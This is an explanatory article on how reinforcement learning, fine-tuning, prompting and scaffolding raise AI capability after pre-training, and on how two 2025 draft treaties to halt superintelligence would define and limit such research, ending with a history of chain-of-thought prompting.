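# Reinforcement learning, post-training and inference-time methods under restrictions on AI research

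## How a trained model is made more capable, and what a research ban has to define

Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, prompting, search and agent software can all make an artificial intelligence (AI) model more capable after its first and largest training run. Proposals to halt or cap the training of the most powerful models often also restrict research that would make AI more capable by other routes. Whether that restriction covers work on existing models depends on how its drafters define the research. The definition is hard to write because the methods range from weeks of computation on hundreds of chips to a sentence typed into a chat window.

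The systems at issue here are mostly large language models, neural networks that take in text and predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A model's predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network. To train a model, developers repeatedly feed it text, compare its predictions with the actual next tokens, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token.

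### From raw text to a working model

Commercial developers publish little about this process, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages for a version with 32 billion weights.

The team first pre-trained the network on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and computer code, which comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb. This took about 45 days, most of them on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Two much shorter stages followed, one on selected mathematics, code and worked reasoning, the other on long documents. The result was a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions.

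Post-training is any later training that changes the weights. For the reasoning variant, Olmo 3 Think, it had three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the team trained the model on examples of long reasoning that end in an answer. In direct preference optimization, they adjusted the weights to favor the better response in each pair. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generated its own attempts at problems, a verifier judged them, and the training software made the rewarded attempts more probable. A verifier is a program or model that judges whether an answer or a step is correct. It can compare the final answer to a math problem with a known one, or run tests on code.

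The first reasoning model took about 56 days to train, 47 for the base and 9 for post-training, and cost $2.75 million, assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour. The base model scored 43.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the 3.1 version scored 96.2% after further reinforcement learning. The team used different test suites for base and finished models, which may account for part of that gap.

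*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the chip-hours used to train the same models. The base model and the supervised fine-tuning on reasoning together took 1.12 million chip-hours. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning for the reasoning variant took about 97,000, or 9% as much. The further reinforcement learning ran for 21 days on 224 chips, or about 113,000 chip-hours. Since this is more than 97,000, the published figure presumably excludes the extension. Including it would raise the 9% to about 19%.

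Inference means running the finished model. The weights stay fixed, but the results can still improve. A user can ask in the prompt for step-by-step reasoning. A developer can have the model produce a hundred answers and use a verifier to pick one. A scaffold, meaning ordinary software around the model, can give it tools, a memory and a loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. Training and scaffolding are often used together. For example, the Olmo team trained another variant, Olmo 3 Instruct, to write function calls, which are requests that a program outside the model carries out. The ability to write these requests is in the weights.

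### Why compute caps lead to rules on research

A cap on training compute is meant to limit capability because, with a given set of methods, models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But methods improve. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, treats better algorithms and data as a multiplier on compute, so a method that halves the compute needed for a given result is worth as much as twice the chips. The essay's best guess is that the multiplier grows about tenfold a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If a treaty capped training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP while research continued at the tenfold pace, a run at the cap two years later would match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. At the low end of the interval, it would match a run of only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

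*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt. The estimate is based on the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute, and it implies that the compute needed for a given level halves about every two months. The author weighted the levels subjectively to get the overall rate.

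Both estimates describe progress without a compute cap, and a cap would stop some of it. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, to reach an existing level of capability with less compute. But Epoch AI points out in an essay that this can't take the small model beyond the large one's capabilities. Some methods also help mainly at large scale. In experiments covered in the same essay, the advantage of the transformer (the architecture of current language models) over an older design grew from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶, and two changes of this kind accounted for most of the measured efficiency gains. A cap would hold those gains roughly where they are. But the experiments were tiny by commercial standards and excluded post-training. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities rose over the preceding year without much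 growth in training compute, which it attributes largely to better data. A compute cap would not prevent that kind of progress, which is the argument for restricting research as well.

### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for comparing methods such as prompting tricks with bigger training runs. A method's compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute would give the same improvement as the method. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP solves 40% of a set of problems, and 50% with a new method. If a model without the method needs 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training to solve 50%, the method's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

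In general, let C be the training compute of the original model, p its score, and p* its score with the method. Let C′ be the compute that a model without the method would need to score p*. The gain is C′/C. This definition assumes that developers use compute optimally in each case, so that C is the least compute that yields p.

Davidson and colleagues took all their results from other researchers' papers, mostly on models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations, and estimated each method's gain in one of two ways. Where a small model with the method beat a large model without it, the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small model's gave a lower bound. For instance, a model with 6 billion weights, using a verifier to choose among its answers, beat one with 175 billion on school mathematics. The larger model had used about 26 times the compute, so the gain exceeded 26. Otherwise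 they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. In one study of verifiers, a 200-fold increase in pre-training compute raised a score by 20 points and feedback on each reasoning step raised it by 8, which gives a gain of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

They sorted the methods into five types. The table gives one example of each, with the one-time compute it required as a share of the original training compute, and the cost of using the model afterwards as a multiple of the earlier cost.

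| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Cost of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, which asks for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
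| Solution choice | A verifier that picks among 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that a model wrote and a program checked | over 22 on coding puzzles | about 0.04% | unchanged |

Most of the methods surveyed had gains above 5, some above 20, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Epoch AI's web summary, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gives the gains as 5 to 20 times at under 1% of the cost, though further down the page it gives the typical range as 5 to 30. By the paper's estimate, training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. A university group could afford either sum, and a determined individual could afford the smaller one. These figures leave out labor, which can be considerable. The study of step-by-step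 feedback used 800,000 human labels, which would take more than a thousand hours even at five seconds each.

Each gain in the headline range applies to a particular test. Toolformer's was over 20 on arithmetic but negligible on translation, although the model had access to a translator. A gain can also be high because extra training compute barely helps on that test, so almost any improvement looks enormous. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting (submitting the most frequent of many answers), the straight-line method gave a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics test, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some such results look implausible. Many of the models were not optimally trained, which biased the estimates, and researchers tend to publish results on tests where their methods do well. The measure doesn't work for many agents, because no language model of any size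 can do their tasks alone. Even with these limitations, the results suggest that cheap methods improved performance on particular tasks by as much as about ten times the training compute would have, and sometimes more.

How the gains combine is a separate question, and perhaps a more important one for policy. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns, since multiplying the gains would soon give absurd totals, but they lacked the data to say how steeply returns fall. In follow-up work for SaferAI, which assesses AI risks, Eli and Joel tried to turn the survey into a trend over time and concluded that they would need data from new experiments.

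### Estimates since the arrival of reasoning models

The 2023 survey predates reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applied the same measure to them. The analysts fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of earlier OpenAI models against their pre-training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute such models would need to match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, they would need about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o, which the analysts treated as o1's predecessor. Estimates from other tests and from a pair of Anthropic models ranged from 1 to 100 times, centered on about 10. The analysts thought the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute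 than their predecessors.

They compared one Anthropic model with its extended thinking switched on and off, and attributed roughly half of the gain to the training and half to the longer answers. If the total gain is tenfold, each half is a factor of a little over three. The split is fragile because it depends on how long the model thinks and on a guess about which earlier model it came from. It still matters here because a rule on training would restrict only the half that comes from training. The gain also varied across tests. About a tenth of them showed essentially no improvement, while mathematics, where answers are easy to check, improved a great deal.

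Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until 2024, most language models took about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, for example $200 million against $2 million. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training could give the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training. Developers responded by spending more on post-training, by one estimate increasing it tenfold every four months, a pace the analysts did not think could last much more than a year. The 9% for Olmo 3, or 19% with the extension, is well above the old 1%, and post-training is now a substantial part of the compute budget, at least for developers who want the best results.

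It is less certain whether all this made AI progress faster overall. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, which "roughly coincides" with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. However, the change came five months before o1, and the timing alone doesn't separate the effect of post-training from that of everything else that changed. Developers' remarks are consistent with the index. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, the Olmo researcher Nathan Lambert quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that most of the improvement in Claude 3.7 came from post-training.

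None of these sources gives a reliable figure for how much of all progress comes from post-training. Epoch AI notes that existing estimates of software progress don't fully capture post-training, because companies disclose too little about the compute they spend on it. Anthropic has published an informal estimate of threefold a year for post-training, without supporting reasoning. Dividing Epoch AI's tenfold guess for all software by an earlier estimate of threefold for pre-training gives about the same number, but this is weak evidence for Anthropic's figure because both inputs have error ranges of more than a factor of ten.

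### Three tests for a definition

A drafter can restrict or exempt a method based on whether it changes a model's weights, how much compute it uses, or how it affects the model's capability.

Engineers can usually tell before they begin whether a method will change the model's weights, which makes the weights test easy to apply. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights, while prompts, scaffolds and majority voting do not. But whether a method changes the weights is a poor guide to its importance. The rule would cover a fine-tuning run at a thousandth of the original cost but not an agent that makes 80 times as many calls to an unchanged model. The rule also has to specify whether training a helper model counts. In the school mathematics example above, the gain from verification came from fine-tuning a separate model as the verifier, with no further change to the weights of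 the model that wrote the answers.

A compute test would suit a regime that already caps compute, since inspectors would be counting chips and operations anyway. But as Davidson and colleagues pointed out in 2023, monitoring for large training runs would not detect methods that use so little compute. An exemption for anything under 1% of the original training compute would let through most of the methods they surveyed. The rule must also specify what to count. Morrison and colleagues found that 87% of the energy in the reasoning variant's own post-training went into generating attempts at problems, which is technically inference, while the chips that adjust the weights stood idle about three quarters of the time. A threshold that counted only the adjustment would miss most of the run. Depending on its wording, a threshold could also include or exclude experiments and failed runs, which made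 up 82% of all the compute behind the Olmo 3 family, and the generation of synthetic training data, which took a further 4.9 million chip-hours on another machine.

The effect test comes closest to targeting what the proposals are meant to prevent, and it would treat a powerful scaffold and a powerful training method alike. It is also the hardest to apply, because researchers often learn what a method does only by trying it. A ban on methods that raise capability would therefore in practice ban attempts or intentions. The size of the effect also depends on the model and on how capability is measured, and larger models often gain more. The rule would cover safety work too. Davidson and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating a model for dangerous abilities use the best enhancements available, since others may add them later. An evaluator who follows that advice does much the same engineering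 as a developer who wants a better product.

An effect test must also define what counts as an increase in capability. Elicitation draws out an ability that a model already has but does not reliably show. Extension gives a model, or a system built on it, an ability it did not have before. A ban limited to extension would leave much post-training unrestricted if Interconnects is right that reinforcement learning mostly reinforces behavior latent in the base model, a claim that other researchers dispute. In 2025, treaty drafters working on two texts had to decide whether to cover post-training and prompting before that dispute was settled.

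## Two draft treaties of 2025 and where they place post-training and prompting

Neither of the two draft treaties has legal force. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Its drafters write that they are not policymakers and offer it as an illustration of useful provisions. The second is a revision of the first, published with notes on each article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). All four authors belong to MIRI's technical governance team.

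Both draft treaties prohibit artificial superintelligence, which the drafters define as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity." Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the capability of the resulting system, but they write that no one can confidently predict it. The drafters therefore restrict large clusters of AI chips, the compute used in a training run, and research that would get more out of either. People could keep using existing models, though chips in large clusters would be supervised.

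The drafts differ most in who makes the decisions. The book's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference in which every member state has a vote. The November agreement would give the power to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, each with a veto. The council would oversee a Coalition Technical Body that works out definitions and thresholds.

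### How the November agreement defines training

Article II of the November agreement defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters (its weights), whether by gradient-based methods or by other kinds of search or learning. Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. This is almost exactly the weights test, since a process that doesn't change the weights is not training, however much compute it uses. Under this definition, fine-tuning a helper model, such as a verifier, is a separate training run with its own compute count.

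The draft agreement defines post-training as any training run after a model's pre-training. It also includes all training of models created before the agreement takes effect. If a company resumed ordinary pre-training of a 2025 model on new text, that would count as post-training.

The agreement sets a lower compute limit for post-training than for training in general because many powerful models are already public. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have released the weights of many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from using these models, but the drafters think governments can stop people from modifying them heavily.

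According to the notes, the lower limit is meant for models that predate the agreement, but Article IV applies it to every post-training run, so a developer who pre-trained a new model under the agreement would face the same limit on all later stages. Another drawback of the rule is that the later the agreement takes effect, the more capable the models that people may keep running and, within the limit, keep post-training.

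Under Article II, developers must also count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent in the 16-bit number format FP16, whichever is higher. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in the 8-bit format FP8 as in FP16, but under this rule a developer can't halve the official size of a run by switching to FP8.

The definition is less explicit about which operations belong to a run. The attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning are part of the process that optimizes the weights, so they presumably count. The definition doesn't mention training examples that another model generated months earlier, so it is less clear whether those count.

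### Three thresholds and the time it takes to reach them

The November agreement has a Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP, a Strict Post-training Threshold of 10²³ and a Strict Threshold of 10²⁴. The book's treaty uses the same numbers but does not name the thresholds. Scher and colleagues set the Strict Threshold slightly below the training compute of strong models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to leave room for better algorithms. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

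The thresholds work together with a limit on chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility where inspectors can monitor it. A cluster of exactly 16, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, may be kept elsewhere. The amount of training people could do out of inspectors' sight therefore depends on how long such a cluster takes to reach each threshold.

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at 50% of their peak FP8 speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. That is about 989 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 1.58 × 10¹⁶ for all 16. At this rate, 10²² operations take about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Scher and colleagues give the times for 10²² and 10²⁴, and the time for 10²³ follows from the same arithmetic. The table adds the time in FP16, also at 50% of peak, and the cost of renting the chips for the FP8 run at $2 an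 hour each.

| Threshold | Rule | Time in FP8 | Time in FP16 | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Runs above it need a report and approval | 7.3 days | 15 days | $5,600 |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on larger post-training runs | 73 days | 146 days | $56,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all larger training runs | 2 years | 4 years | $560,000 |

In their notes, Scher and colleagues accept that someone could reach the bottom threshold on undeclared chips and consider reaching the top one somewhat impractical. They do not discuss the middle threshold, which matters most for models that already exist. A group with 16 H100s could exceed the post-training limit in about ten and a half weeks. That would violate the agreement, which also forbids using small clusters for prohibited training, but monitoring large clusters would not reveal it. The book gives eight H100s as a clearly safe limit, and Scher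 and colleagues allow that their limit of 16 may have to come down to that. With eight chips, the same run would take about five months. Reinforcement learning would probably take longer than these figures suggest, because it often leaves chips idle.

For example, training the Olmo 3 base model took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over the top limit. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning for the reasoning variant took about 97,000 chip-hours. If these were all H100 hours, the chips could have performed at most 3.5 × 10²³ operations in FP16. The work would then have exceeded the post-training limit only if the chips averaged more than 29% of their peak speed and the two stages counted as a single run.

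Methods that use less compute would fall well below the limit. In the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. For gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 1% is 5 × 10²². A run of that size would need approval, but it is half the size at which the ban starts. A run at 0.1% of the original compute would not require a report. The post-training limit mainly stops reinforcement learning on the scale of recent commercial models, and most of the survey's low-compute gains would remain available.

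The agreement also leaves a gap for repeated runs, because its limits apply to each run and no clause adds up successive runs on the same model. The definition of a training run does include large-scale hyperparameter searches (trials of many training settings) and iterative self-play. Both consist of many smaller rounds, so an inspector could argue that a planned series is one run. But a developer who post-trains a model, tests it for a month and then post-trains it again could reasonably argue that these are two runs. Eleven runs of 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP would exceed 10²³ FLOP in total, and the developer would not have to report any of them. On 16 H100s, they would take about 76 days. The gap matters less above 10²² FLOP, where inspectors have to approve each run and could refuse the next. A cumulative count for each model would close the gap, but developers would then have to keep records of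 small runs that the agreement otherwise does not regulate.

### Approval and the whitelist

The government concerned must report any training run between 10²² FLOP and the applicable ban threshold in advance, and provide all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause if it observes worrying capabilities. It can also grant exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

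The inspectors also check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body maintains. Under the book's treaty, which has no whitelist, a developer could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The whitelist instead forbids a new training method in larger runs until the technical body approves it. It would also help inspectors detect banned research, because an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of it.

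Scher and colleagues propose no entries for the whitelist. A whitelist that included the reinforcement learning algorithms of 2025 would let developers keep applying them to new problems in runs of up to 10²³ FLOP, while one limited to older fine-tuning methods would stop most of this work above 10²² FLOP. The choice of entries could therefore matter as much as the thresholds. The whitelist does not affect runs below 10²² FLOP or software that uses an unchanged model.

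### Two versions of Article VIII

Limits on compute would weaken over time if research continued. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, well below Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold for software progress as a whole. To keep the same control over capability at the threefold rate, governments would have to shrink the largest cluster allowed without monitoring from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and fewer than one after three. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The limit would then reach the level of a home computer in three and a half to five years, or in about two years at the tenfold rate.

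Scher and colleagues give two further reasons to restrict research. First, a single innovation can bring years of progress at once. They cite innovations that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning as a major risk because these could come with little warning. Second, approaches other than deep learning might need far less compute. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea but consider it necessary here.

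Both drafts put the restriction in Article VIII, but the wording changed considerably between *Article VIII* of the book's treaty and the November version.

| Subject | Book's treaty | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | Research that advances the frontier of AI capabilities or undermines the treaty's measures | Research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
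| Training methods | Improvements to "methods used to create frontier models" that raise capability or make AI cheaper to develop, deploy or use | Improvements to training methods for general-purpose systems that bring a significant gain toward superintelligence or a dramatic saving in compute |
| Distributed training | All distributed or decentralized methods, and methods suited to consumer hardware | Methods that would enable work on superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that aim to evade the compute thresholds |
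| Other approaches to AI | All research beyond machine learning | Only research that meets the general standard |
| Chips | Better fabrication and more efficient designs | The same |
| Exemption | None in the article | Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, that does not advance general capabilities |

In both drafts, a Research Controls division sorts restricted research into two classes. Governments must monitor research in the controlled class and prevent research in the other, which the book's treaty calls banned and the November agreement calls prohibited. Both drafts also forbid funding, teaching, publishing or otherwise assisting research in this second class. Neither draft assigns any kind of research to either class.

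The book's wording is broader, covering any improvement in capability, however small, and any gain in efficiency, including the efficiency of using a finished model. Read literally, it restricts almost all research on post-training, since researchers in that field are nearly always trying to make models more capable or more efficient. The November version sets a higher threshold but gives no way to measure a "significant" increase in capability or a "dramatic" reduction in compute. Suppose a new fine-tuning method has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on a broad set of tests. Gains of that size were common on individual tests in the 2023 survey. At a threefold annual rate, that is about a year and a half of progress, and officials could reasonably disagree about whether it is dramatic or ordinary.

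The exemption for specific applications is as hard to apply as any other test based on effects, because it depends on whether the research advances general capabilities. The agreement encourages research such as a hospital fine-tuning a model to read scans. But a training method developed for one field may work in many others, and the researchers may not know this at the start.

### A run can be legal as training and illegal as research

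Article IV limits training runs by their size, while Article VIII limits research however little compute it uses. A project therefore has to satisfy both articles.

A university group might test a new reinforcement learning algorithm on a small open-weight model using 10²¹ FLOP, which would take less than 18 hours on 16 H100s. Under Article IV, the group would not need approval or have to report the run. But if the algorithm would significantly increase the capability of general-purpose models, the work is restricted research under Article VIII, and the Research Controls division could prohibit it. Publishing the algorithm would then be a violation as well, even if the group never ran it again.

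If the same group trained the same model on the same chips with an established algorithm, neither article would stop it. Article VIII restricts improvements to methods, and here only the model improves. The two runs could look almost identical to anyone monitoring the chips, but their legal status would differ only because of how new each algorithm is and what effect it is likely to have.

This arrangement is deliberate, because the compute thresholds would soon become ineffective if researchers could freely test new methods in small runs. But it still allows existing models to become more capable. Developers could apply every post-training method known when the agreement took effect, as long as they kept each run within the thresholds and used approved methods in the larger ones. Stopping all improvement would require a much stricter limit on ordinary fine-tuning.

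Enforcement would also differ between the articles. Under Article II, unauthorized AI development that violates Article IV is presumed to be aimed at creating superintelligence. No such presumption applies to a small run, so officials would have to show that the research was likely to have the prohibited effect. They would rely more on interviews, informants and auditors than on records of chip use.

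### The conflict over prompting and inference

The clearest conflict in the November text concerns methods that improve results without changing the weights. Both drafts define "methods used to create frontier models" in Article II. The definition includes architectures, data generation, training algorithms and post-training, but excludes "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting."

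Article VIII of the book's treaty restricts improvements to the methods in the definition. Because of this exclusion, research on better prompts falls outside that restriction even if it greatly increases what a model can do. The exclusion also narrows the reference to cheaper use, which would cover a training method that made a model cheaper to run but not software that ran the same weights more cheaply.

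The November agreement keeps the definition as item 19 of Article II, but its rewritten category in Article VIII no longer uses the defined term. The term appears nowhere else in the agreement, so the definition's exclusion of prompting no longer limits anything.

The new wording may still leave prompting out, because it refers to methods for training general-purpose AI systems, and the agreement's definition of training does not include prompting. This is probably the most natural reading of the category, but the list of categories may be incomplete, since it follows the phrase "Restricted research includes." The general standard at the start of the article covers research that would materially advance toward superintelligence and is not limited to training, so a new way of using a trained model could meet it.

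The notes to Article VIII support the broader reading. Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would have to cover any research that could make AIs more capable, explicitly including better algorithms for either stage of training and for running a trained model. If that reading is right, item 19 is misleading, since it suggests that methods such as prompting are outside the restriction. The mismatch may be an oversight, since the definition fits the book's version of Article VIII and could have been left in during the revision. As commentary, the notes would presumably carry less weight than the articles in a dispute, but they are the best evidence of what the drafters meant to prohibit.

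In the notes to Article XIII, which provides for reviews of AI progress, Scher and colleagues give the example of a new prompting method that makes an old model perform much better on an important evaluation. They want the technical body to track such discoveries, and they expect some progress that nobody can effectively stop. If reviews reveal a change, the body can revise the compute thresholds or the definition of restricted research.

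Lower thresholds would not help much against a discovery of this kind. They would limit the next training run, but anyone with the old model's weights could still run it with the new prompt. A wider definition of restricted research might prevent further discoveries but could not undo one already public. The parties would need controls on inference to limit the use of the model itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework focuses on preventing training and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

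The plan therefore depends on existing models staying below a dangerous level even as people find better ways to use them. In the notes on chip monitoring, Scher and colleagues judge that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgment is now more than a year old, and because of how the agreement treats older models, it would have to hold for every model released before the agreement took effect.

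Exempting research on inference would leave open an important source of improvement, which by Epoch AI's rough split accounts for about half of the gain from reasoning models. Restricting it could affect anyone who systematically tests prompts or writes software around a model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, while people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI number in the millions or tens of millions. A ban on inference research would bring the agreement much closer to regulating the larger group.

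### Later versions and other proposals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented a shorter version of the paper under the same title at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. This version contains only the main argument and refers readers to the full paper for the text of the agreement, so it does not resolve the conflict over inference. It repeats the warning about innovations in inference and fine-tuning and gives the thresholds of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but omits the separate limit on post-training. MIRI's May 2026 summary includes all three thresholds and quotes the November wording on training methods, but does not mention prompting.

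In an online discussion of the November paper, a reader summarized Article VIII as a committee that decides what counts as research toward artificial general intelligence and bans it. A co-author replied that he and his colleagues did not have good answers about the article's details, and that he would probably spend a couple of months on the problem as his next large project. The reader had suggested several alternative tests. Under one, developers would have to declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, and the task could not be as broad as predicting text. Under another, a system would be illegal if other researchers could copy it into a different field and it worked well there. Both tests concern how general a system is, so they could apply to a method whether or not it changes the weights. But they would be hard to apply to research on language models, which are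 general from the start.

Some calls for a halt do not specify methods. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. As Scher and colleagues describe it, the demand concerns the outcome. Anyone who turned it into law would still have to decide whether a reinforcement learning run or a better prompt counts as development.

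Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to their own agreement. The United States and China would first exchange information about AI hardware and research, then notify each other of major training runs and disclose what their most consequential systems can do. They would not have to share weights or algorithms. They would negotiate compute limits and research restrictions at a later stage, so until then companies could continue all their work on post-training and inference.

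A halt that targets hardware would treat training and inference more alike. Scher and colleagues consider ending production of AI chips or destroying existing ones, either of which would constrain large-scale inference as well as training. They decided against this because they think inspectors can verify how people use chips, and because people would lose the benefits of running existing models.

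## Chain-of-thought prompting, a method found by users

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks a language model to write intermediate steps before its answer. This requires only access to a model, yet in 2022 researchers found that it tripled the score of one of the largest models on a test of school mathematics. Game players and hobbyists had been using the technique since 2020, so a research ban that covered prompting would have had to cover them too.

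### Players and hobbyists in 2020

In December 2019, a Utah startup called Latitude launched AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types an action and a language model continues the story. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* reports that OpenAI later gave Latitude early access to a more powerful model. The model was GPT-3, which players knew as Dragon. It wrote fluent stories but got most simple multiplication problems wrong.

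In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, dates the discovery to July 2020, when players and early customers of OpenAI found that they could get the model to solve such problems by writing a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through them one step at a time. Gwern publicized the finding among GPT-3 enthusiasts, so this is partly a participant's account. The Atlantic ran an article on the episode in 2026, listed in Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* as *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*.

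*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), written much closer to the events, supports most of the story. Reynolds and McDonell wrote that people had mainly shared successful prompting techniques on blogs and social media, among users of AI Dungeon and OpenAI's API. They named a Twitter user, KaryoKleptid, who had used dialogues in AI Dungeon to make GPT-3 break mathematics problems into steps and check possible answers one by one. "Invented" is too strong, though, because researchers had been training models to write out solutions since at least 2017. The users found that a large enough model would do it without special training.

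Reynolds and McDonell also credited Zachary Robertson, whose post *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* describes using AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. He first had it explain a two-step method, prompting it again when the explanation went wrong. He then ran two sessions, one to return the first number and the other to keep a running total. A full run worked after he regenerated two useless replies, but the model struggled to add large numbers. One commenter pointed out that in demonstrations like this the person writing the prompts does a lot of the work. Another commenter tried the same opening question and got a poor answer. Robertson thought any patient person with a spare hour could reproduce the result.

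### The experiments of 2022

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on five families of models. For most of the mathematics tests, the researchers put the same eight solved problems before each question. The standard version gave only the answer to each solved problem, while the chain-of-thought version also included steps that one of the researchers had written by hand.

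In one of their examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt included another solved problem with only its answer. When the prompt also showed the working for that problem (5 tennis balls and 2 cans of 3 make 5 + 6 = 11), the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the method raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9%. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 with a verifier had scored 55%, whereas Wei and colleagues did no training. However, the gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with standard prompts. On the easiest problems, which take a single step, even large models improved very little or did worse.

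In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used no solved problems in the prompt. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, then gave the model's response back to it and asked for the final answer. They mostly used text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model already trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Accuracy was higher still, at 93.0% and 48.7%, when the prompt included eight solved problems with steps.

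Some of the other gains depended on the wording of the prompt that asked for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, writing out steps raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. With a different answer prompt, the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them. The first prompt had apparently kept the model from giving a usable answer, and writing out steps fixed that. On MultiArith and GSM8K the choice of answer prompt made little difference, so the evidence that writing out steps helps is much better for arithmetic than for general knowledge.

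### Why written steps help

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it produces, about two operations per weight. In a model with 175 billion weights, that is about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A direct answer of five tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹² operations. A worked solution of 45 tokens, about the length of the one for the apples, takes nine times as many.

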